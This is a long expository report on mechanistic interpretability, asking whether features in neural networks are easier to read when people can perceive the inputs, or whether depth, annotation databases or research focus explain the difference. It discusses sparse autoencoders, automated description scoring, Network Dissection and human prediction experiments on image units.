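# Why the internals of AI models are easier to read when people can see, hear or read the inputs

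## What it means to read a layer

Neural networks are the programs behind most current AI systems, including image classifiers, chatbots and robot controllers. Engineers design the training process, which then sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Interpretability is the field that works out what those numbers do. Its best-known findings come from networks whose inputs people can see, hear or read. For example, researchers have found parts of image networks that respond to curves, and parts of language models that respond to words about returning. They have had more trouble with networks that take in joint angles, protein sequences or gene counts. The kind of input may explain the difference, but so may where the parts being studied sit in the network, which databases are available, or what researchers expect to find.

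*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides interpreting a network into three steps. Researchers split the network into parts (decomposition), propose what each part does (description), and test the proposal (validation). A failure at any step can make a layer look unreadable.

### Layers, units and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and turns it into another list, h:

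h = f(Wx + b)

Here W is a grid of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, and each position in h is a unit, or neuron. The next layer applies the same kind of rule to h. Depth is the number of layers between the input and the layer a researcher wants to read.

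Some units stand for one thing, but many are harder to read because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues mention a unit in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

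Researchers therefore tend to look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to some property of the input, and it may spread over many units. The definition remains unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered limiting the word to properties that people can understand, but they wanted to leave room for others. For example, AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might learn a feature for a chemical structure that nobody at first recognises. The choice matters for this report because the narrower definition would count only features that people can read.

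Features can also outnumber units. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and demonstrated it by training a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition causes interference, because activity in one feature registers as faint activity in its neighbours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with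 less interference.

Units can become mixed even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off unit and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each requires the network to predict a different next word. If the unit switches on for only one feature, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the mixed unit.

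### Sparse autoencoders

To pull such mixtures apart, researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of thousands. It has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(E(h − q) + p)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + q

The encoder turns the layer's activations h into a much longer list z, in which each entry is the strength of one feature. The decoder rebuilds an approximation, ĥ, by adding up the columns of D in proportion to those strengths. Each column is the direction in which its feature pushes the layer. E and D are grids of weights, and p and q are offsets. Training looks for values that make the following sum small:

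‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, and so favours solutions in which most of them are zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues used this method to split a layer of 512 units into 4,096 features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SAEs that expand 2,304 activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, into 16,384 features.

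The result is a useful but incomplete approximation of the layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then performed like one trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. When a researcher fails to find readable features in a layer, the SAE may therefore be the cause.

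### Reading from the input side and from the output side

Input-side readability is how well a description of a feature predicts which inputs activate it. Output-side readability is how well the description predicts what changes when somebody alters the feature. A description can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition, and that pushes the model towards the concept of war. The two are related (trade war, bidding war), but a researcher who knew only one would predict the other badly.

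Gur-Arieh and colleagues test how well a description fits a feature's inputs and outputs separately. In the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first group produces the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers hold the feature at a high value while the model being studied continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge model reads the three sets of text and picks the one that fits the description, so a random guess is right a third of the time. Descriptions written from activating inputs generally did better on the input test, descriptions written from output effects did better on the output test, and combinations usually did best on both.

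In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined features for which they had reliable descriptions of both what activates the feature and how it affects the model's output. The two descriptions were not equivalent in 70.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between their input-side scores and how well their features steered a model's output (a rank correlation of about 0.30). Being able to tell what activates a feature is therefore poor evidence of knowing what it does. This will matter most for robots, where the output may be as hard to perceive as the input.

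### How a language model scores a description

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to inspect. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4. It read text on which a unit of the older model GPT-2 was active and wrote a short description. It then used the description alone to guess the unit's activation at every token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

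r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

A perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 units of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

Guessing a number for every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marks in a passage sit on the right tokens. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a form of detection. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the procedure for one feature runs as follows:

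1. Run the model on a body of text and record the feature's activity at every token.
2. Cut out windows of 21 tokens: 12 around the highest peaks, 7 chosen with a probability proportional to activity, and 10 chosen at random.
3. Show a language model 10 of the peak windows and 5 of the proportional ones, with the active tokens in brackets, and have it write a description.
4. Shuffle the remaining 14 windows, remove all brackets, and have the judge use the description to list the windows that activate the feature.
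5. Count a window as active if the feature exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value anywhere in it. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge got right.

The number needs a baseline. Ten of the 14 test windows are random, and a sparse feature is usually inactive on random text. A judge that always answered "none" would then be right on 10 of 14, or 71%. The method also has less obvious weaknesses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as the text sample changed scores more than the design of the SAE did, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that simple rules can achieve some scores without using the description. The method also assumes that the judge can understand the windows. A language model reads English very well, but it is far from clear that it reads columns of joint angles equally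 well.

### Why the first layer is special

Before the function f is applied, a unit in the first layer has the value w·x + b, where w is the unit's row in the grid W and b is its offset. That row holds one weight for every number in the input, such as one per pixel or one per joint. Of all inputs of the same overall size, a scaled copy of w raises the unit's value most. The row is therefore a template, and anyone who can display the input can display the template in the same format. *Visualizing Weights* notes that researchers often publish pictures of the first-layer weights in image networks, which connect directly to the red, green and blue channels, but rarely look at the weights of any other layer.

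A second-layer unit also has a row of weights, but that row has one entry per first-layer unit, so it does not have the shape of a picture. Multiplying the two layers' weights together gives a row that does, and without the function f between the layers, that picture would correctly show what the unit responds to. With f, it can be completely wrong. Take two first-layer ReLU units with opposite templates, w and −w, and no offsets. One responds to an edge that runs from light to dark, the other to an edge that runs from dark to light. A second-layer unit that adds them up computes |w·x| and responds equally to both edges, but multiplying the weights gives w − w = 0, a blank picture. To describe the unit, a researcher has to collect or synthesise inputs that activate it and look for what they share. Strictly speaking, the same applies to an SAE feature on the first layer's activations, since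 those activations have already passed through f.

Text needs one more step because a language model replaces each token with a learned vector, often thousands of numbers long, before the first layer. The template has the same format as that vector, so a person can't read it directly. Elhage and colleagues explain that the individual numbers in such a vector have no meaning of their own, because one could scramble all the vectors with an invertible transformation, undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights, and have a model that behaves identically. The researcher therefore compares w with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by the result, which turns the template into a list of words.

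That list describes the response to a token on its own, but most language models mix in information from earlier tokens almost immediately. Liu and colleagues measure the response directly at any depth by placing each vocabulary token in a short frame such as "The …" and recording the feature's activation. Descriptions that started from this probe had an input-side score of 88.5% after refinement, compared with 91.4% for those that started from examples in a large body of text.

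A similar shortcut works at the output end of a language model. The model's last step turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply that step directly to a feature's direction to see which tokens the feature promotes. This skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it works better for features near the output, much as interpreting features from their inputs works better near the input.

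### One first-layer unit, five inputs

The following cases are constructed, with weights chosen for clarity.

A unit that takes an 8 by 8 patch of greyscale pixels as input has 64 weights. Suppose the weights are positive in the left half of the patch and negative in the right half. Displayed as an image, they form a bright area beside a dark one, and a person with normal sight recognises a vertical edge without any training.

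For sound, suppose the input is 25 milliseconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, or 400 numbers, and the weights rise and fall in 11 even waves. That corresponds to 440 cycles per second. Played once through a loudspeaker, the weights sound like little more than a click, but in a loop they produce a steady tone, the A above middle C. Listening does not reveal how the unit depends on the tone's timing. If the same tone arrives half a cycle later, it sounds the same, but the weighted sum turns negative and a ReLU unit without an offset outputs zero.

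When the inputs are tokens, a unit's weights look like noise until the researcher ranks the vocabulary by how closely each token's vector matches them. The top of the list might then be Monday, Friday, Tuesday and Sunday. Reading the weights this way requires the model's table of token vectors and a knowledge of English.

The state of a robot arm with seven joints is a list of seven angles. Suppose the unit has a weight of 0.7 on joint 2, −0.7 on joint 4, and zero on the others. This template is the shortest of the five, and a bar chart shows it completely, but it is also the hardest to picture. Whether "more of joint 2, less of joint 4" extends the arm or folds it depends on how the manufacturer mounted the joints, which direction counts as positive for each, and where zero lies. To tell, a person needs a model of the arm and preferably a rendering (a conversion of the data into a form people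 can perceive), such as a video of a simulated arm as the two angles change. A single pose would not be enough, because many poses give the unit the same value.

Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES, in which aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Suppose that a network reads six characters at a time, and that comparing one of its units with the table of characters shows that the unit activates only on `C(=O)O`. Anyone can see those characters, but it takes some chemistry to know that they belong to an ester the first time they appear in aspirin and to a carboxylic acid the second time. It takes more to notice that `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` is also aspirin, and that the unit never activates on that spelling. A reader who can see exactly which characters the unit matches could therefore still mistake it for a detector of a chemical group.

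### Perceivable, named and annotated inputs

These cases give the reader different kinds of help. A perceivable input is one that a person can sense directly or read. A named input is made up of numbers or symbols that each have a name, such as "joint 4". An annotated input has parts that experts or databases have labeled, such as a stretch of protein labeled "binding site".

| Input | Perceivable as it stands? | Do its elements have names? | Possible annotations |
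|---|---|---|---|
| Image patch | Yes, by looking | No, only positions | Objects, textures |
| Short sound | Yes, by listening | No, only moments in time | Words spoken, instruments |
| Token | Yes, by reading | Yes | Grammar, topic |
| Seven-joint arm state | No, until someone renders it | Yes | Stage of a task, such as "grasping" |
| Molecule as a string | The letters are, the molecule is not | Yes, atoms and bonds | Chemical groups, toxicity |

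Naming an input is easy to confuse with perceiving it. A researcher can say "joint 4 at 1.2 radians" without any idea of where the hand is. Nobody needs names for individual pixels to see what an image shows. Annotations can stand in for perception, but only for properties that somebody has already thought to label.

### Kind of input and depth are separate claims

Readability may depend on the kind of input, so that at a given depth people read features better when they can perceive what goes into the network. It may also depend on depth, so that for a given input people read features better in layers close to it. Both claims could be true, and people can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

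The first-layer argument supports the depth claim, and it holds for any list of numbers, whether or not a person can perceive what they stand for. It guarantees a template in the input's own format, but not that anyone can make sense of that format. An edge detector in the first layer of an image network is consistent with both claims, that depth is what counts and that the kind of input is, so it can't be used to choose between them. A more informative test compares the first layer of a network that takes in joint angles with a late layer of an image network. The joint-angle layer should be easier to read if depth is what counts, and the image layer should be easier if the kind of input is.

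## Four explanations of why some layers are easier to read

If the kind of input matters, the reason may be that people can see, hear or read some inputs, or that some kinds of data already have established names and databases. If depth matters, the likely reason is that layers near the input compute simple functions. Both effects could also come partly from which inputs and layers researchers have studied. These explanations are largely reconstructed from remarks that researchers made while arguing for something else. Each is set out below as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can identify the faulty premise.

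### Perception

1. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers gather inputs that activate it strongly and look for what they share.
2. People quickly recognise what a set of pictures, sounds or sentences has in common, even when they have no word for it.
3. They rarely manage this with columns of numbers or with codes such as protein sequences.
4. Therefore, at a given depth, features are easier to read when people can perceive the input.

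Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) come closest to defending this view in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They paired each unit of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a synthesised image that activates it strongly. They consider images the most natural symbols for what an image network has learned, and expect audio clips to play that role for sound. Words lose information, as when the label "floppy ear" covers several GoogLeNet units that seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears. Other patterns look familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

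Text fits the view because people can read. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), an early study of protein models, notes that language models automate something people can already do, while protein models also deal with biological processes that nobody fully understands. When a language model writes the descriptions, the view also depends on that model having learned something like human perception from human text and images. A future model might instead learn to read joint angles directly. Its descriptions could predict activations well but mean little to the people reading them.

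People can see the inputs to every image network, but some of these networks are easier to read than others, so something about the network must matter as well as perception. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its units "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and they were still investigating why.

### Distance from the input

1. A first-layer unit compares the input with a single template.
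2. A deeper unit combines many such comparisons, and each added layer gives it more ways to respond.
3. The more ways a unit can respond, the harder it is to describe.
4. None of this depends on what the numbers in the input stand for.
5. Therefore features become harder to read with depth, whatever the input.

Counting makes the second premise more precise. As long as the same first-layer ReLU units stay on, a second-layer unit (before its own ReLU) is a plain weighted sum of the input, with one template. The template changes when a first-layer unit switches on or off. With n first-layer units and d numbers in the input, the second-layer unit has at most this many templates:

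C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n, and is zero when k is larger than n. For ten first-layer units, the maximum is 1,024 if they take in a patch of 64 pixels and 968 if they take in seven joint angles. Trained networks may use far fewer, but by this calculation a short list of joint angles does little to simplify even the second layer.

*Visualizing Weights* supports the argument as it applies to image networks. To interpret weights beyond the first layer, a researcher has to know what the units at both ends of a weight respond to, trace influences that pass through intermediate layers, and choose among a huge number of weights. For example, one unit that detects cars responds roughly to windows above wheels. A researcher can see this in its weights only by already knowing which earlier units respond to windows and which to wheels,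 so a mistake about one layer can carry over to the next. The extension of the argument to proteins, joint angles and every other input is a reconstruction that no one has defended in full.

The third premise is the weakest, because a complicated computation can have a short description if the language has a word for the result. A unit that responds to dogs depends on the pixels in a very complicated way, yet "dog" may describe it well. The first-layer unit that weighs joint 2 against joint 4 has only one template, but few people could say what it means.

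### Names and databases

1. A written description can only use concepts that somebody has.
2. Checking descriptions of thousands of features takes labeled examples, and tools that compare features with the labels.
3. Some kinds of data have plenty of these resources and others have few, whether or not people can perceive the data.
4. Therefore researchers can read features where they have a vocabulary, labeled data and tools.

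The best case for this view comes from DNA. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on one of the model's layers with the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, and described the work in *Interpreting Evo 2*. The researchers compared many of the resulting features with established biological concepts. Goodfire acknowledges that even experts struggle to read DNA directly, but some features corresponded to boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA, and introns, the parts that the cell cuts out.

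*Contrastive feature search*, a blog post about interpreting biological models, comes close to stating the view. According to the post, without annotations, neither a language model nor a very experienced biologist can work out what a DNA or protein feature means from the sequences that activate it most. This may be less true of more capable language models. Nobody has defended the same claim for every kind of input.

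A domain can have one of the three resources and lack another. Robot engineers have a name for every joint, but few labels for combinations of joint angles. Text has an enormous vocabulary, and language models can supply both labels and tests. Protein researchers have Swiss-Prot, a database that experts review by hand. *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (2026) reports about 570,000 entries there, compared with more than 200 million unreviewed sequences in its sister database, TrEMBL. The experts can't work fast enough to close the gap.

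A database can also cover many proteins but few of a model's features. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of SAE features in protein models, labeled fewer than 20% of the features with Swiss-Prot concepts. Supporters of the names view can blame gaps in the database for the rest, but they could say the same about any unread feature. The view becomes testable only if they predict which features new annotations will make readable.

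### Search

1. Many methods can find only the concepts that researchers specify in advance.
2. Researchers often judge the other methods by whether people can label the results.
3. Researchers have put more effort into familiar concepts, and into images and text, than into joint angles or gene counts.
4. Therefore the share of features that seem readable partly measures where researchers have looked.

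*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activity, needs examples labeled with that property. Network Dissection, a method for image networks, compares units with a fixed list of visual concepts. Researchers who look for "persona vectors", directions that correspond to character traits, start with a written description of the trait. Pierucci and colleagues therefore call much of interpretability "methodologically anthropocentric" and say its findings are not an unbiased census of what models contain.

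SAEs don't need a list of concepts, but anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are rarely active and that each lies along a straight line, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts the interpreter already has.

Suppose that an image network and a robot network each have 1,000 features, of which 300 match concepts that people have. Researchers test for 80% of those concepts in the image network and 8% in the robot network. Even with perfect tests, they find 240 readable features in the image network and 24 in the robot network. The image network then appears ten times as readable, although both networks have the same number of features that match human concepts.

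Pierucci and colleagues write about language models, so applying their argument to differences between kinds of input is again a reconstruction. They also expect language models to share many concepts with people, because people wrote most of the training text, which means that on their account some of the readability is real.

### Where the views combine and where they conflict

The pictures of first-layer weights in image networks fit all four explanations. Each unit has a single template, and people can see it and have names such as "vertical edge" for what they see. Researchers also know to expect edges, which helps explain why they publish these pictures so often.

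Annotations can also store the results of perception, as when people look at photographs and label them. Swiss-Prot's experts can't see what a protein does, so they combine evidence from several tools instead. A researcher can then use their conclusions to read a feature by looking only at the label.

The perception view and the names view differ on patterns that people can recognize but have no name for. Someone who can pick out the shimmering light on water in new photographs has read the feature under the perception view, even if they have no short description of it. An automated interpretability score would probably undercount such features, because it tests a written description. Researchers who use these scores to compare images with proteins are therefore measuring something closer to what matters under the names view.

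The distance and names explanations differ on which layers should be easiest to read. Annotations such as "binding site" describe a function, and a network may need several layers to compute anything that matches it. Under the names explanation, readability could therefore peak in the middle of a network, but under the distance explanation it should already have fallen by then. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, which tests Evo 2 against annotations of the human genome, reports particularly good results for features from intermediate layers. This favours the names explanation, although features can only score well on a benchmark made of annotations if they match those annotations.

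Supporters of the perception and search explanations also disagree about how to find unfamiliar features. Olah and colleagues recommend using typical examples rather than words to show abstractions foreign to people, since nobody has to choose a concept in advance. If they are right, looking at examples partly corrects the bias that Pierucci and colleagues describe, but not if researchers then report only the features they can label.

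### What each view predicts

The table applies the premises to five cases. A random-weights control repeats an analysis on a network with random weights, to show what the method finds when the network has learned nothing. A joint-state encoder is the part of a robot's network that first processes the robot's proprioceptive state, the numbers that describe its body, such as joint angles.

| Case | Perception | Distance | Names and databases | Search |
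|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layer of an image model | Readable by looking at examples | Harder than the early layers | Readable where features match named objects or textures | Readable for the concepts researchers test |
| Early layer of a protein model | Hard without a rendering | Easy | Hard if the annotations describe only larger structures and functions | Seems hard until researchers test suitable concepts |
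| Random-weights control | Examples share little that people recognise | Early layers stay simple, deep ones are harder | Few matches beyond chance | Many apparent matches |
| Robot's joint-state encoder | Hard as numbers, easier as video | Easy | Hard, because few combinations of angles have labels | Seems hard because few researchers have looked |
| Domain that gains a large annotation database | Little change | No change | Large rise for the concepts it covers | Rise, partly matched by the random-weights control |

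The deep image layer is the least useful for telling the views apart, because three of them imply at least some success in reading it. The joint-state encoder is more useful, because only the distance view implies that it will be easy to read.

The new database is harder to interpret because more labels bring more accidental matches. Suppose a meaningless feature has a 1% chance of appearing to match any given label. With 100 independent labels, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000, a match is almost certain. A larger database could raise the number of labeled features without helping anyone understand the network. The rise supports the names view only if it is larger in the trained network than in the random-weights control. Even then, supporters of the search view could reply that the features were always readable and researchers only lacked the labels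 to look for them. The two sides would then agree about the data but disagree about whether "readable" means readable in principle or readable with the resources at hand.

### Four questions that divide the views

Researchers could test whether looking helps by giving one group of people the raw inputs that activate a feature and another group a rendering of the same inputs, then asking both which new inputs will activate it. If the perception view is right, the second group will do better. But a rendering can add information. A video of a robot shows the shape of its arm, which the joint angles leave out, so a fair comparison would give the first group the arm's shape in another form, such as a table of measurements. If the group with the video still does better, the benefit comes from seeing the arm rather than from extra information.

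To test whether depth makes layers harder to read, researchers need to compare layers in the same network, using the same method and similar SAEs. A steady fall in readability with depth would support the distance view, especially if it appeared for both images and joint angles. A peak in the middle layers would count against it. Researchers also need to decide beforehand what form the descriptions will take, because a deep feature may be easy to describe as "dog" but almost impossible to describe in terms of pixels.

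Researchers could use protein models to test whether annotation can replace perception, because people can't perceive what a protein does but experts have labeled many proteins. They could hide some of the annotated proteins, use the rest to describe the model's features, and test whether the descriptions predict the features' activity on the hidden ones. If the descriptions do about as well as those of image features at a similar depth, perception isn't necessary. If they work only for properties already in the annotation database, annotation is a partial substitute.

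The explanations based on perception, distance and names mostly concern inputs, so they leave open whether readable features drive behaviour. The search view gives more reason for doubt, since a feature may match a concept that researchers looked for without affecting what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activity in a network represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. For an ear feature in a dog classifier, researchers would first check that the feature is active on pictures of floppy ears. They would then remove its activity to see whether the classifier recognises fewer dogs. Finally, they would insert the activity while the classifier processes a picture of a cat, to see whether it treats the cat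 as having floppy ears. A good label guarantees only the first result. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could also find a feature, alter it and get the same change in behaviour every time, and still have no human concept for what it represents.

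## Images: how much does looking at features help?

The perception view should hold best for images, because sighted people can take in the whole input at a glance and researchers can show them as many examples as they like. If people still can't tell what a feature in an image network responds to, then being able to perceive the input isn't enough to make a network readable.

### Edges and synthetic pictures

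The practice of studying what a single unit responds to comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording cells in its visual cortex, and found cells that responded to edges at a particular angle. Pictures of first-layer weights show that image networks have similar units in their early layers. Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that some early layers closely resemble, or even match, hand-designed edge detectors.

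For deeper units, researchers often synthesise a picture instead. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains how this works in GoogLeNet. The researcher starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activity, and adjusts all the pixels to raise it. After many repetitions, the result approaches an image x that makes the following as large as possible:

a(x) − λR(x)

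Here a(x) is the unit's activity, usually averaged over all positions in the image. R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural (a form of regularisation), and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the method mostly produces noise, full of fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. This seems to be partly because many networks shrink the image as they process it, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the pixel adjustments.

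Researchers can suppress the noise by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also weakens real edges. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each adjustment, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third method is to train a second network on real photographs and search only among the images it can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. All of these methods push the result towards something people recognise, so a recognisable picture is weak evidence that the unit itself is readable.

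A single picture can also mislead. For one GoogLeNet unit, the method produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then added a term that favoured differences among several pictures. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

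### Matching units to labeled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's eye with a database. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people or software had labeled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The method then handles each unit as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and record how active the unit is at each position.
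2. Mark the positions with the strongest 0.5% of activations, and scale them up to the size of the image. Call the marked area M.
3. For each concept, compare M with the area L that carries the concept's label, and divide the overlap by the combined area, summed over images: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
4. Count the unit as a detector of the best-matching concept if this ratio (the "intersection over union") exceeds 0.04.

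Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which look for the same patterns at every position in an image. Detectors of colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth. They also showed people 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people who had described the units in earlier work, and others from Network Dissection.

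| AlexNet layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units for which raters accepted a human description | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Of those, units for which raters accepted the automatic label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The first row mostly rises with depth, though it should fall if the distance view is right. The second row shows the effect of a database lacking the right words. Broden has 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours, so in the first layer it often had no good label for a pattern that people could describe. The perception and names views therefore both explain part of the table. However, the test was easy, because raters only had to judge whether a phrase fitted images they could see.

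In another experiment, Bau and colleagues kept the images the same but rotated the 256 units of the network's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network computes exactly the same outputs, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. How readable a layer seems therefore depends partly on which directions in it a researcher examines, even when people can see the input.

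Freiesleben considers the matches themselves unimpressive. If M and L each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels passes the threshold, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. Even the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.3, and in one network as many as 37 units match "airplane". Later work by some of the same researchers found that removing units reduced accuracy on the affected classes by only about 8% on average.

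The method partly explains the low ratios. Suppose a concept covers 5% of the image area. A unit's marked area covers only 0.5%, so even if all of it lies inside the concept, the ratio can't exceed 0.1. Marks placed at random would score about 0.005, so the threshold of 0.04 is almost nine times the chance level. A unit can therefore be a reliable sign of a concept while missing most of it. This doesn't answer the objection about removing units, which concerns what they do rather than what activates them.

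### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

A stricter test is to have people make predictions from what they have seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed each participant nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought would activate the unit more strongly, so random guessing would be right half the time.

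In the main experiment, ten people answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than chance. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew how image networks work. Accuracy was high across most layers. These results support the perception view's claim that people can see what a set of pictures has in common without training and without having to name it. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't say how the participants had done it.

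The researchers had made the task as easy as possible by choosing new photographs from the extremes of each unit's activity. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated this task on 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 online participants, and then tried harder versions. On the easy task, with photographs as examples, people scored around 80% for every model. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

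For two of the models, the researchers then drew the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top. These photographs still activated the unit more strongly than about 99% of images did. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had seen photographs as examples, and almost to chance when they had seen synthetic images. People had learned to recognise the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which is only a small part of knowing what the unit responds to.

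Even the easy scores are probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have fallen to 50%, but they scored 60% on the ResNet-50 network and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. They could still reject the new photograph that resembled the weakly activating images.

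In the earlier study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that ViT-B/32 is the more readable of the two. But the ranking depends on how one corrects for the baseline. If people either understand a unit and answer correctly, or don't understand it and score at the baseline, then the share who understand is (p − b)/(1 − b), where p is the score and b the baseline. This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is almost no difference. A comparison between images and joint angles would need the same care, since wrong answers may be easier to rule out for one kind of input than for the other.

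### Seventy million units

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, they calculate

m(q) = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples)

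and convert the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α(m(q₊) − m(q₋)))

Here q₊ is the photograph that activates the unit more strongly, q₋ is the other one, α is a constant that the researchers fitted to human answers, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Across the units that people had judged, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the scores to pick easy and hard units that nobody had tested, and 236 new participants did much better on the easy ones.

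The researchers used the automated score to compare more than 70 million units in 835 models. Readability started high in the early layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that, and dropped again in the last tenth. For the main types of layer, deeper layers scored higher overall, with a correlation of about 0.85 between depth and the average score. The early fall fits the distance view, but the long rise doesn't. Both this study and the 2023 one left out the very first layer, where the distance view should fit best.

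The 2023 experiment with people found no clear effect of depth in most models. The exceptions were two CLIP models, whose later layers were easier to read. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, so their later layers may line up with words, as the names view suggests. But they were also trained on 400 million images, compared with about one million for the ordinary versions of the same networks. The experiment can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data.

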